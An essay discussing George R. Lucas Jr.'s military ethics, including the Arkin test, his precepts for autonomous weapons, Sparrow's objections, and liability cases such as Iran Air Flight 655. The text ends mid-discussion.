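# George R. Lucas Jr. on the ethics of military robots, lethal autonomy and cyber weapons

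## Lucas's career and approach to military ethics

George R. Lucas Jr. is an American philosopher who works on the ethics of war, particularly the use of drones, robots that could choose their own targets, and cyber weapons. He taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis and at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. His main claim about armed robots is that they need to work safely and reliably, and to obey the law of war at least as well as a person doing the same job, but don't need a conscience or any other feature of a moral agent. He holds the people who design, buy and use these robots responsible for what the robots do, and would rather govern those people through professional codes and existing law than through a new treaty. Much of his writing on robots argues against Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which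 want a treaty that bans these weapons outright.

### From particle physics to the Naval Academy

Lucas took a physics degree at the College of William and Mary in 1971. Penn Law's short biography, *George R. Lucas, Jr* (2019), mentions a prize for student research in particle physics, which the *Physical Review* published two years later. Sandstrom, in a profile for the magazine of the Phi Beta Kappa honour society, writes that Lucas began graduate work in physics at Northwestern University but soon changed direction. He finished a doctorate in philosophy there in 1978, on G. W. F. Hegel and Alfred North Whitehead, the English mathematician who came to hold that the world consists of processes rather than lasting things. Lucas spent ten years as general editor of the critical edition of Whitehead's works. The Center for Process Studies' profile page, *George Lucas*, gives his latest post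 as a visiting professorship in Whitehead's name at Southern Illinois University.

Sandstrom traces Lucas's interest in military ethics to the Vietnam War, which was going on while Lucas was a student. If so, it took him a long time to publish a book on war, since the earliest one that the 2019 biography lists is *Perspectives on Humanitarian Military Intervention*, from 2001.

Lucas taught philosophy at Santa Clara University before moving to the Naval Academy, where he held the Distinguished Chair in Ethics at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership. He then became professor of ethics and public policy at the Naval Postgraduate School. That last move probably matters most for his writing on robots. The school's students included defence engineers, and its researchers were working on unmanned underwater craft for reconnaissance, according to Viodi's *Robot Morality* (2013), a report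 of a talk Lucas gave at Santa Clara. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Students, Faculty Explore Ethics of Unmanned Combat Systems* (2015) describes a session where students and faculty from both of Lucas's naval schools discussed the subject with junior officers of the US Third Fleet. In that setting, an ethicist's audience may be the people who will build or test the machine. The question tends to shift from whether anyone should build it to what it would have to do before it could be used, and Lucas writes mostly about the latter.

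### The ethics of a profession

Lucas gives a general account of the field in *Military Ethics: What Everyone Needs to Know*, a question-and-answer book that Oxford University Press published in late 2015 with a 2016 date. Its central idea is that soldiering is a profession, like medicine, and that a profession's ethics develops largely from within.

Lucas's account is roughly that people who do the same dangerous job come to share certain values, and the job gives them duties that nobody else has. Now and then some of them reflect on what they and their colleagues do, and conclude that part of it is unworthy of the profession. Over millennia, such conclusions become custom, and the custom becomes the basis of the international law on how wars may be fought. On this view, the law is basically a record of what good soldiers came to expect of one another, rather than something civilians imposed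 on reluctant soldiers. If that is right, the natural place to look for rules about a new weapon is the practice of the people who use it.

Christopher Booth, a US Coast Guard officer who reviewed the book, thinks the military profession is a good judge of itself. He says in *Book Review* that when members of the armed forces fail to uphold their core values, the military acts swiftly to correct the matter and makes sure that the mistake does not happen again. Lucas's view would face few difficulties if that were reliably true, but the *Routledge Handbook of Military Ethics* (2015), which Lucas edited, is less optimistic. Its opening chapter, by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is titled "Military Ethics: A Discipline in Crisis", and Jessica Wolfendale contributes a chapter on military culture and war crimes. The Handbook tries to find the dilemmas and principles that the military services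 of many nations have in common, and it counts recent technology among the challenges to them.

A further difficulty, especially with robots, is that many of the people who write a weapon's software are civilians at private companies, and it isn't obvious that they belong to the profession whose norms are supposed to guide them.

The second half of Lucas's *Military Ethics* deals with challenges to the profession and includes a chapter on drones and robots, alongside chapters on private security contractors, humanitarian intervention and cyber security. Lucas presents military robotics as one of several developments that are transforming military professionalism. He therefore treats robots as a new circumstance in which members of an old profession have to work out what they owe to enemies, civilians and one another, rather than as a subject that needs a separate ethics. Booth thought this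 half more successful than the first, and described unmanned systems, cyber warfare and humanitarian intervention as still posing "serious and unresolved dilemmas" for military leaders.

In *Postmodern War* (2010), which introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Lucas argued that robots, cyber weapons and non-lethal weapons may make war the path of least resistance instead of the last resort, but may also make it less indiscriminate and closer to law enforcement by international coalitions. In *Ethics and Military Strategy in the 21st Century* (2019), he argues against Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as an instrument of state policy and gave ethics a marginal role. According to the summary in the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Featured Videos*, Lucas holds that warfare has changed so much that political success now depends wholly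 on the moral judgment of strategists and combatants. This is a strong claim, and defending it would require explaining how some belligerents behave badly and still win.

### The legal and technical terms

The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also known as international humanitarian law, governs how wars may be fought. Two of its duties come up often in arguments about robots. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, not civilians. *Proportionality* is the duty not to attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain.

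Suppose an army wants to destroy an ammunition store that stands beside a block of flats. Under the principle of distinction, the army may aim at the store but not at the flats. Proportionality also requires the commander to call off the attack if the likely deaths in the flats are out of proportion to the value of destroying the store. Good sensors might help a great deal in distinguishing a store from a flat, but they would not by themselves determine how many deaths are too many, and the law has no formula for this.

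In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013), an essay in the *Utah Law Review*, Lucas describes proportionality as "economy of force", which ordinarily means using no more force than the task needs. This is a little loose, because an army can use the least force that will do the job and still kill more civilians than the job is worth.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They can be much narrower than the law, since a commander may order a patrol to hold its fire even against a lawful target. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to review new weapons before fielding them, to make sure that they are not indiscriminate by nature or likely to cause unnecessary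 injury.

A remotely piloted system is an uncrewed vehicle that a person steers and fires from a distance. Most armed drones of the 2000s and 2010s were of this kind, including the American Predator and Reaper. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The *Yale Law Journal* article mentions automated sentry guns in South Korea and Israel that come close to this. They pick out targets and alert an operator, but they are not autonomous weapons because the operator decides whether to fire. A naval drone that lands itself on a moving aircraft carrier is not an autonomous weapon either, because it only flies itself and does not choose targets to attack.

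In his favourite illustration, from *Automated warfare*, Lucas imagines a crewed vessel that releases several unmanned craft to keep watch near disputed islands in the Pacific. One of them finds a rival power's submarine surveying the ocean floor for minerals, and the submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that is administered by a third country and closed to military vessels. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or break off. Lucas argues that programmers can fairly easily give the unmanned craft the same instruction. This builds the relevant law into its rules of engagement, so the craft doesn't have to make its own judgement about sanctuaries.

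The case is well chosen but perhaps too easy, because the forbidden zone is a line on a chart and there are no civilians on the seabed to confuse with combatants. Lucas knows this. In *Robot Morality*, a summary of the same Santa Clara talk, Green reports him saying that engineers start with what is easy and move towards what is hard, and that the robots of the day could not technically handle ground fighting like that in Afghanistan. Lucas also told the audience that Pentagon guidelines let a robot be autonomous or lethal but not both, which made the guidelines sound stricter than they were. The Pentagon's 2012 directive set special requirements for autonomous weapons, including "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not ban them outright.

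### Targeted killing and the machines that carry it out

Public debate about military robots in those years was mostly about American drone strikes on selected individuals in places such as Yemen and Pakistan. When someone at Santa Clara asked whether the United States relied too much on drones for this, Lucas distinguished the policy of targeted killing from the drones used to carry it out. In his reply, which Viodi printed, he said the policy had "very troubling moral and legal implications". But he pointed out that special forces had also carried it out against Osama bin Laden and Navy sharpshooters against Somali pirates, and that covert agents do so too. "It is the policy, not the platform, which needs examination," he said. He added that he suspected the country had come to rely on the policy too much, and that the drones' science-fiction air made it harder to think about clearly.

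If it is wrong to kill a suspect without trial, it is wrong with a rifle as well as a drone, and improving the aircraft won't make it right. Nor does the absence of a pilot obviously make the killing wrong if it would be permissible with a rifle. Lucas also complains that the dispute over drone strikes draws attention away from uses of robots that hardly anyone would object to, such as exploring booby-trapped caves at Tora Bora, dismantling roadside bombs and carrying casualties off the battlefield.

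Still, the platform can affect the policy. A government that would not risk a pilot or a commando team may well send a drone, and so may kill more people than it would have with the older means. Lucas said something close to this in *Postmodern War* when he remarked on the path of least resistance. More generally, the political scientist Benjamin Banta reports in *The Sort of War They Deserve* (2018) that scholars in the ethics of technology have largely abandoned the idea that technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people choose. So Lucas's advice seems right for judging a particular strike, but less so for a legislature deciding whether to buy a drone fleet.

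### The complaint about the word "ethics"

By 2013 Lucas had lost patience with how people were conducting the debate. On the first page of the Utah essay he complains that moral language "has served us poorly" in arguments about new weapons and now adds to the confusion, because people use the word "ethics" for different things. Some mean personal or cultural intuitions about right conduct, some mean good outcomes, and others mean obeying the law. If three such people are asked whether an armed robot is ethical, one may say no because the idea revolts them, another yes because fewer people will die, and the third that it depends on the rules in the software. They will probably think they have contradicted one another, though they haven't. Lucas writes that many engineers and officers who hear the word conclude that they are dealing with technologically illiterate Luddites who want to stop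 progress.

Lucas proposes that critics and builders of unmanned systems agree on engineering specifications and operational outcomes that incorporate the main ethical concerns, instead of critics raising moral objections to the systems. The military and its engineers would then have to build to those specifications if they can, "and otherwise to desist until they succeed", so a weapon that can't meet them would not be fielded. Lucas would require systems to operate safely, reliably and in full conformity with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, at least as well as humans do. He calls this the Arkin test, after the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

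Requiring legal compliance is plainly an improvement for engineers, who can't test whether a machine meets a requirement to "be ethical." But it doesn't remove the moral disagreement. Somebody still has to decide which ethical concerns are the main ones, and by settling on legal compliance Lucas has in effect picked one of the rival meanings of "ethics" from his own list. The specification doesn't address the objection that it is wrong for any machine to decide to kill a human being, however accurately it does so. Lucas also continues to use moral language himself, since the rules he proposes later in the essay refer repeatedly to "morally justifiable" missions.

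Banta opens with Lucas's complaint and shares some of it, but sees a danger in focusing too much on the present. He draws a comparison with the bomber. In 1923 jurists, military experts and diplomats from six countries drafted rules of air warfare that condemned any air attack that could not be carried out without bombing civilians indiscriminately. The rules never came close to ratification. Many of the bomber's moral critics wanted to abolish war altogether and had no patience with regulating it, while enthusiasts such as the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet maintained that aircraft had made the immunity of civilians obsolete. Raids on whole cities followed in the Second World War. This history supports Lucas's suspicion that lofty moral talk can crowd out workable rules. But the 1923 draft was fairly specific, even covering the treatment of munitions factories and their workers. It ran into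 trouble partly because its drafters could not settle who counted as a civilian, a question that better engineering would not have resolved.

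## The standard Lucas sets for lethal machines

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist after whom the Arkin test is named, argues that robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, summarises his reasons. A robot can take more risks to confirm a target, may have better sensors, can quickly combine information from many places, and doesn't get frightened or angry. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. According to Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, he cited a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture, and reasoned that robots need only improve on the human record. Lucas keeps this comparison but drops the idea of building ethics into the machine.

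### Arkin's governor and Lucas's test

Arkin proposes building ethics into robots with an ethical governor, a software component that checks each decision to attack before the robot can fire. If the robot's targeting software proposes firing a missile at a truck, for example, the governor checks the proposal against prohibitions that programmers have taken from the law of armed conflict, such as a ban on firing at ambulances, and against the orders for the mission, which might confine attacks to one valley. The governor blocks any attack that would break any of these rules and allows the rest. Arkin would also let a human operator follow the robot's reasoning and intervene.

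A governor of this kind depends on accurate sensor data. If its sensors identify an ambulance as an ordinary truck, the governor will permit an unlawful attack even though its rules are correct. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes this point, but his deeper objection is that the governor is built as if ethics were a list of clear rules with a clear order of priority. He thinks that even deciding whether a killing is murder requires a grasp of intention, legitimacy and justice. In his view, only a full moral agent could behave ethically.

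Lucas can agree with most of that, because he isn't asking for an ethical machine. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes in the Utah essay, where he describes computer models of moral reasoning as possible but highly speculative. According to Green, Lucas said at Santa Clara in 2013 that a machine definitely cannot have a conscience. He preferred to ask whether engineers could design a robot that complies with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and answered "maybe". The Arkin test is therefore a requirement on behaviour, which a governor or some quite different design might meet.

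The Utah essay cites Lucas's article "Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics" (2011) for the origin of the test and his chapter "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry" (2013) for the demand that machines be safe, reliable and lawful. It then turns the standard into Precept 5, one of eleven rules for people who build and use these systems. In a note, Lucas compares the Arkin test with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation passes for a person's. Both tests consider only behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, because never breaking the law would help a machine pass the Arkin test but would also make it easy to tell apart from a human army. Lucas also concedes that calling the Arkin test a test of robot "morality" is misleading, since it measures legal compliance.

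### The argument for using the machine

Lucas builds up to Precept 5 from the four precepts before it.

Precept 1 holds that a lawful and morally justified mission remains so when an army changes the technology, for instance by replacing a pilot with demonstrably reliable software. This doesn't cover weapons that treaties already ban, weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, or weapons that are evil in themselves. (The ethicist Wendell Wallach would put lethal autonomous systems in that last class, and Lucas accepts that this would make the precept moot for them.)

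Under Precept 2, an army must reduce the risk to the people it sends on such a mission as much as it can. Under Precept 3, it does not owe the enemy technological equality. Lucas is answering people who think drones are unfair, and he says they confuse war with a sporting contest like jousting. Precept 4 requires the army to use whichever available means should allow the closest compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

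Under Precept 5, an army may therefore use a machine alongside people or in place of them once someone has shown that it obeys the law and its orders at least as reliably and consistently as people do in similar circumstances. The precept also makes using the machine a moral requirement when it promises both less risk to the army's own people and better compliance.

The requirement seems to follow when Precepts 2 and 4 favour the same choice. When they don't, the five precepts give no ranking. For example, a machine might obey the law better than a crew would, but break down so often that technicians have to keep recovering it under fire. Precept 4 would favour the machine, and Precept 2 would probably favour the crew.

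There's also a mismatch between Precepts 4 and 5. Precept 5 compares the machine with people, whereas Precept 4 tells the army to choose the best means it has, which might be a machine whose targets a person checks. A machine working alone could therefore pass the Arkin test and still be the wrong choice under Precept 4. (Precept 6 separately requires human oversight of lethal attacks.)

The argument also assumes that the mission is justified, so it doesn't justify an aggressor's use of robots, however accurate they are. But I doubt this condition would restrain many governments, since hardly any consider their own wars unjust.

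### Scripted missions and the sea

Lucas has in mind jobs like that of the unmanned craft that follows a rival's submarine to the edge of a closed marine sanctuary. "Automated warfare" calls such missions "highly scripted". The craft's orders are to search, find and report, then carry on or return to a rendezvous point. Cold War submarine commanders worked from much the same decision tree. A captain who must ask headquarters or break off has little discretion, so the machine doesn't need much judgement to do the job as well. Green reports Lucas's general point that robots are very unlikely to get more authority than human commanders in the field.

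Asking headquarters can be difficult, however. Sparrow and Lucas, who take opposite sides in the wider debate, point out in their joint article *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016) that communication through water is difficult and that a submersible may reveal its position by transmitting. Lucas's craft can avoid this problem by giving up the chase, which works because doing so is lawful and harms nobody. A rival captain who knew this could escape every pursuer by heading for the sanctuary, but that would work equally well against a crewed submarine with the same orders.

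Arming the craft complicates matters. Sparrow and Lucas think distinction is generally easier at sea than on land, since there are fewer civilians and almost no commercial traffic under the surface. But they list cases where it remains very hard. An autonomous vessel may recognise the class of a warship without knowing whose navy it belongs to. It would have to recognise surrender from signal lights, flags or a change in posture, and it shouldn't attack a ship too badly damaged to fight or to signal. A merchant ship may also be carrying enemy troops, and the machine can't board it to check.

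Sparrow and Lucas disagree about proportionality. Sparrow thinks judging it requires an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks the chance that machines could judge it better than humans is an important part of their promise. Both agree that damage to the marine environment makes proportionality hard to calculate, because currents spread debris and people disagree about what a reef is worth.

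In his own article, Sparrow comes fairly close to Lucas's view of where to begin. He accepts that machines might identify military targets reliably, perhaps more reliably than people, in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on artillery, if commanders confine them to a marked-out area. He doesn't expect them to do so when fighting insurgents or infantry in cities.

When Lucas spoke at Santa Clara, he could say that lethal autonomous robots didn't yet exist, but now they do. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) draws on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Sparrow had in mind restricting the area, but a drone with that instruction doesn't distinguish between targets at all. Its attacks are lawful only if whoever drew the boundary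 made sure that everything inside was a legitimate target and would stay one, and a soldier who tries to surrender stops being one. An infantryman with the same instruction would be expected to hold fire then, so it's hard to see how the drone could pass the Arkin test.

### Counting errors

To pass under Precept 10, a machine must meet or exceed quantitative benchmarks for human performance in the conditions where it is expected to be used. Someone has to determine those benchmarks before testing.

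As an invented example, suppose human crews wrongly engage 4 of every 1,000 contacts, and a navy wants to be 95% confident that its new machine does better. If the machine were only as good as the crews, its chance of completing 750 independent trials without a mistake would be 0.996 to the power of 750, or just under 5%. So about 750 error-free trials would be enough.

Good machines would usually fail too. A machine with half the human error rate has only a 22% chance (0.998 to the power of 750) of completing the 750 trials without a mistake. The navy could instead run about 4,900 trials and allow up to twelve mistakes. That test would be just as strict with a machine that only matched humans, but the better machine would pass it about four times in five. Some 4,900 realistic trials is a lot for a weapon, though. The human error rate is also uncertain. If it came from one exercise with 1,000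 contacts and four errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per 1,000.

A machine that never fires would also get a perfect score, so the navy needs a second benchmark for legitimate targets missed. Somebody also has to decide which engagements were wrong. That's fairly easy when the contact turns out to be a ferry, but much harder when it was a warship with civilians nearby, because experienced officers may disagree about whether sinking it justified the civilian deaths.

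Even a good score holds only for the conditions of the test. If the navy ran its trials in the open ocean, the results are little guide to how the craft would perform in a strait full of fishing boats, and Precept 10 would require new trials. But an enemy has every reason to create conditions nobody anticipated, for example by making warships look like merchant ships on radar. Such tricks fool people too, but different crews will tend to make different mistakes, while a hundred craft running the same software may all make the same one on the same day. This seems to me a more serious problem for Precept 10 than the number of trials, because the navy can't fix it by running more of the same trials.

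### Obeying a rule and matching it

Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that compliance is as easy as it looks. Some legal rules are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while others are very abstract. Rules also differ in whether they require an action or only permit it. And they are written in ordinary language. For example, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and what that rule demands depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable".

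Rules also have to be read together. A 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" has come to prohibit assassination in wartime, which few people would guess from the text. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be carrying wounded fighters, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Yet marked ambulances are protected in order to help the wounded, and that reason would seem to apply to the unmarked vehicles too. Schieman thinks a machine would have to weigh considerations like these, as soldiers do.

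A defender of Lucas could reply that a machine doesn't need to understand a rule as long as it acts as the rule requires. Schieman calls this objection compelling but worries about machines that learn from examples. Such a machine might learn only something close to the rule that deliberately attacking civilians is always forbidden, and its builders couldn't inspect it to find out which rule it had learned. He adds that learned systems cope badly with situations unlike their training data. He was writing when ChatGPT was new, and this second worry may soon be outdated, as he more or less admits when he says progress could come sooner than anyone expects. But making the machine more capable wouldn't by itself remove the first worry.

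Lucas's scripted missions avoid much of this difficulty. Lawyers and officers interpret the law in advance and give the craft a concrete instruction, such as not to cross a certain line on the chart. It is less clear what to do when no such line exists. One suggestion is that the machine consult a person whenever it's unsure, but Sparrow replies that recognising a doubtful case takes the same judgement as resolving it. I think he's right about proportionality and wrong about the sanctuary, where the craft only has to know its position.

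### Whether doing as well as people is enough

Suppose the invented navy's machine wrongly engages 2 contacts in 1,000, compared with 4 for human crews, but all its victims are fishermen from one coast, whose wooden boats confuse its sensors. The human crews' mistakes were spread over everyone at sea. Fewer people die in total and the machine meets the benchmark overall, but these fishermen may be in more danger than before. The navy could set a separate benchmark for each kind of vessel, which would require many more trials, but Precept 10 doesn't specify whether it must.

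Sparrow objects to the human benchmark on more general grounds. Suppose one soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants. It's no defence that other soldiers typically kill three. We expect soldiers not to do this at all, even though we know many will fall short. Sparrow thinks an army that sends out a machine it expects to break the rules, and defends this by pointing to the lower number of deaths, is relying on consequentialism (roughly, the view that only outcomes matter), which is controversial in the ethics of war. He is also unpersuaded by evidence that some civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army. When people have to choose between two forces that might kill them, whether foreign or domestic, he says their consent is in many ways coerced.

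The analogy with the negligent soldier seems to me only partly right. A commander choosing between a platoon and a machine isn't in the soldier's position, since either choice will foreseeably lead to some wrongful deaths. It would be odd to choose the platoon because its members could in principle behave perfectly, if the commander knows they won't. You don't have to be a consequentialist about everything to think the number of wrongful deaths matters a great deal here. But Sparrow is right that a better average doesn't excuse a mistake that someone could have prevented.

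Sparrow and Lucas suggest a more practical reason for wanting a higher standard. The law of armed conflict requires all feasible precautions before an attack, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. An unmanned submersible has no crew to lose, so the law might require it to use active sonar, or even to surface, to identify a target, and perhaps to wait for human authorisation. If so, a machine that merely matches a crewed submarine falls short of what the law requires. They also present the counterargument that losing the craft could endanger friendly forces who depend on it, and they leave the balance to international discussion.

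This is a problem for the Arkin test as Lucas first worded it, because "similar circumstances" can't mean that the machine gets the same allowance for self-preservation as a submarine with a hundred people aboard. A small change could probably fix the test. It would ask whether the machine does as well as people would if their own lives weren't at stake, though that human benchmark would be much harder to measure.

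### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's other objection, which no test result would answer, is about how we treat the people we mean to kill. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, what we do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". When a robot selects the target, it can seem that nobody has decided this person should die, and so nobody has recognised the victim as a person.

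Sparrow himself sees a difficulty with this. If the robot isn't a moral agent, it may be better to think of it as a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. That officer doesn't know who will die, but the same is true of someone who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but we treat it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared attitudes. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that killing someone by robot is like treating them as vermin. He thinks this justifies a ban, but admits that the case is weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

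If Sparrow is right, autonomous weapons are evil in themselves and fall under the exception in Precept 1, so Lucas cannot go on to apply the Arkin test to them.

*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), a reply in the same journal, denies that using autonomous weapons differs from using accepted ones in the respect it shows. It adds that if an army could permissibly send soldiers but expects to kill fewer civilians by sending machines, sending the machines is consistent with an ordinary understanding of respect. I find this convincing against the claim that nobody decides. It is less decisive against the appeal to convention, because a society can regard one way of killing as degrading and accept another that is no worse for the victim. But that objection depends on attitudes that could change, since people who dislike the idea of killer robots in a survey might answer differently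 if they believed the alternative was more dead civilians. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow has since extended the discussion from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. The Arkin test isn't much help with those as it stands, because it compares one machine with people doing a similar task, and a whole operation may have no human counterpart.

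## Responsibility for mistakes, and professional rules instead of a ban

A machine can pass the Arkin test and still kill people it shouldn't, because the test only requires it to err no more often than people do. When a soldier kills the wrong person, investigators can ask whether the soldier was careless or malicious. If a machine chose the target, it's less clear whose conduct they should examine. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the worry that a machine could do a serious wrong for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Lucas thinks the people around the machine can take responsibility, and that professional rules and existing law can make them do so without a new treaty.

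### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine knows that they are surrendering and has a reason to kill them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, so the bombing isn't a malfunction. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

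Sparrow's main premise is that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe this to the enemy as a minimal form of respect, and to the relatives of the dead, who are entitled to know who was responsible and why. In practice, courts also can't enforce the laws of war without someone to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that freak accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

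Sparrow then considers who might answer for the bombing. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have done careful work and warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience may also do things they could not predict or control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

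Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007, but he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer doesn't control the choice, and blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

That leaves the machine to blame, but Sparrow thinks we can blame only what we can punish, and punish only what can suffer. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough that we'd owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose of keeping people out of combat.

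Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. An army could make the officer answer for whatever the machine does, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they couldn't prevent. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such machines is unfair either to the officer or to the victims.

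The step about the commander seems the weakest. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites, even though the dog chooses whom to bite. Blame depends on whether the person could foresee the risk and had a good enough reason to take it. But an officer who sends a thoroughly tested machine on a suitable mission isn't like the dog's owner, and Sparrow's problem remains in that case.

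### Lucas's reply

Lucas agrees with Sparrow that a machine can't be held accountable. In the Utah essay he writes that machines lack beliefs, intentions and desires, so by definition they can't commit war crimes. A note to the same essay seems to contradict this, because in it he calls the objection that machines can't be held accountable "largely discredited", but he probably means that the point is true and doesn't weaken his case. In "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry" he assigns responsibility to the whole system of people and equipment. He thinks the law already covers individuals and organisations that are reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using an unmanned system.

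Equipment can't be held responsible for mistakes, so responsibility has to fall on the people involved, and there may be hundreds of them. Suppose a sensor team accepts a small error rate, a testing team runs its trials in good weather, and an officer trusts the resulting score. Each decision may be defensible, but together they can lead to a ferry being sunk. The number of people involved is also growing. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

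The philosophers Simpson and Müller divide responsibility according to how much failure a society tolerates in a technology. Engineers might design a bridge to withstand any flood except one so rare that protecting against it would cost too much. If the bridge falls in an ordinary flood, the engineers have failed. If it falls in the rare one, responsibility depends on whether the authorities set a reasonable limit. Simpson and Müller argue that some malfunctions of lethal robots could be permissible in the same way, provided that the risks fall fairly on the people exposed to them. Governments would then have a duty to regulate the machines. This seems a better answer to Sparrow than Lucas's, because it covers deaths that occur when everyone has followed the rules. It's harder to apply in war, though, because enemy civilians have no say in the limit, while people who live near a bridge usually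 have some.

### Due care, compensation and crime

Lucas sets out his own division of responsibility in Precepts 7, 8, 9 and 11. Precept 7 requires everyone who researches, designs or manufactures these systems to comply with Precepts 1 to 5 and to test rigorously for safety and reliability. Work done in good faith on these terms counts as legal and morally justifiable.

Precept 8 deals with the errors that one should still expect after all this care. Product liability law is to cover them, with full and fair compensation for wrongful death, injury and damage to property. (The text refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", but the definition is in Precept 7.)

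Precept 9 covers culpable ignorance and wilful disregard of the rules, including skipping tests or falsifying their results. Lucas wants such conduct to be punishable as a war crime, reckless endangerment or criminal negligence. Offenders could be tried by the International Criminal Court or a domestic court, and he accepts the death penalty in places that have it.

Under Precept 11, everyone who develops, buys or uses the systems must attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the precepts and file a signed copy of them before continuing to work. Procurement officials must also write the benchmarks for human performance into contracts. Anyone who fails to comply becomes liable under Precept 9 for any phase of their work, including accidents. Read literally, this rule means that an engineer who missed the seminar could be prosecuted over an accident the seminar would not have prevented.

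If, in Sparrow's example, the makers tested the aircraft honestly and the commander used it as intended, then nobody is criminally liable under Precept 9, and the victims' families receive money under Precept 8. Sparrow would say that this is compensation without responsibility. Better testing would tend to increase the share of remaining deaths for which nobody is to blame, because it removes mistakes caused by negligence. But that is hardly a reason to test less, since an army that killed many people through negligence would be worse, even if someone could be blamed for each death.

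A more serious problem is that Lucas presents much of this as existing law. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so culpable ignorance would rarely be enough for a conviction. The United States also isn't a member of the court. Making it a war crime to ignore the precepts would require new law, which Lucas hoped to avoid.

### Iran Air Flight 655

A lawsuit has already tested product liability in war. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The cruiser carried Aegis, a computerised air defence system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. People decided to fire, so Aegis wasn't acting as an autonomous weapon, but the victims' heirs argued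 that defects in its design had contributed to the mistake. They sued the government for negligence, and they sued several companies involved in building Aegis over the alleged defects.

They lost both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The US government generally can't be sued without its consent, and that consent doesn't cover combat activities in time of war. The court held that this exception applied to the undeclared conflict in the Gulf, even if the crew had been careless. The companies had no such immunity, but the court held that the combat exception also barred the claims against them, because in wartime "no duty of reasonable care is owed" to people against whom authorised military force is directed. It therefore never decided whether Aegis was defective.

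This is a problem for Precept 8, which relies on "applicable" product liability law. If a robot rather than a crew had shot down the Airbus, the same reasoning would probably have protected the robot's makers. The United States did pay the passengers' estates, as a concurring judge mentioned, but without acknowledging wrongdoing. A voluntary payment by the government gives the manufacturer little reason to build a safer system.

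Some of the court's reasoning fits robots poorly. The court thought the exception was meant partly to keep sailors from worrying about lawsuits while making life-or-death decisions in combat. An engineer who writes targeting software in an office two years earlier isn't in that position, and some worry about lawsuits might be useful there. The Ninth Circuit also said that courts are capable of handling damages claims over military operations, so Congress could create the liability that Lucas wants. Until it does, most foreign victims of American weapons are unlikely to get what is promised in Precept 8.

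### Who decides to attack

Precept 6 forbids an army to delegate the decision to attack "solely to an unmanned system in the absence of human oversight", and keeps the human operators accountable. But Precept 5 lets a machine that passes the Arkin test replace people. Whether the two precepts are consistent depends on what counts as oversight.

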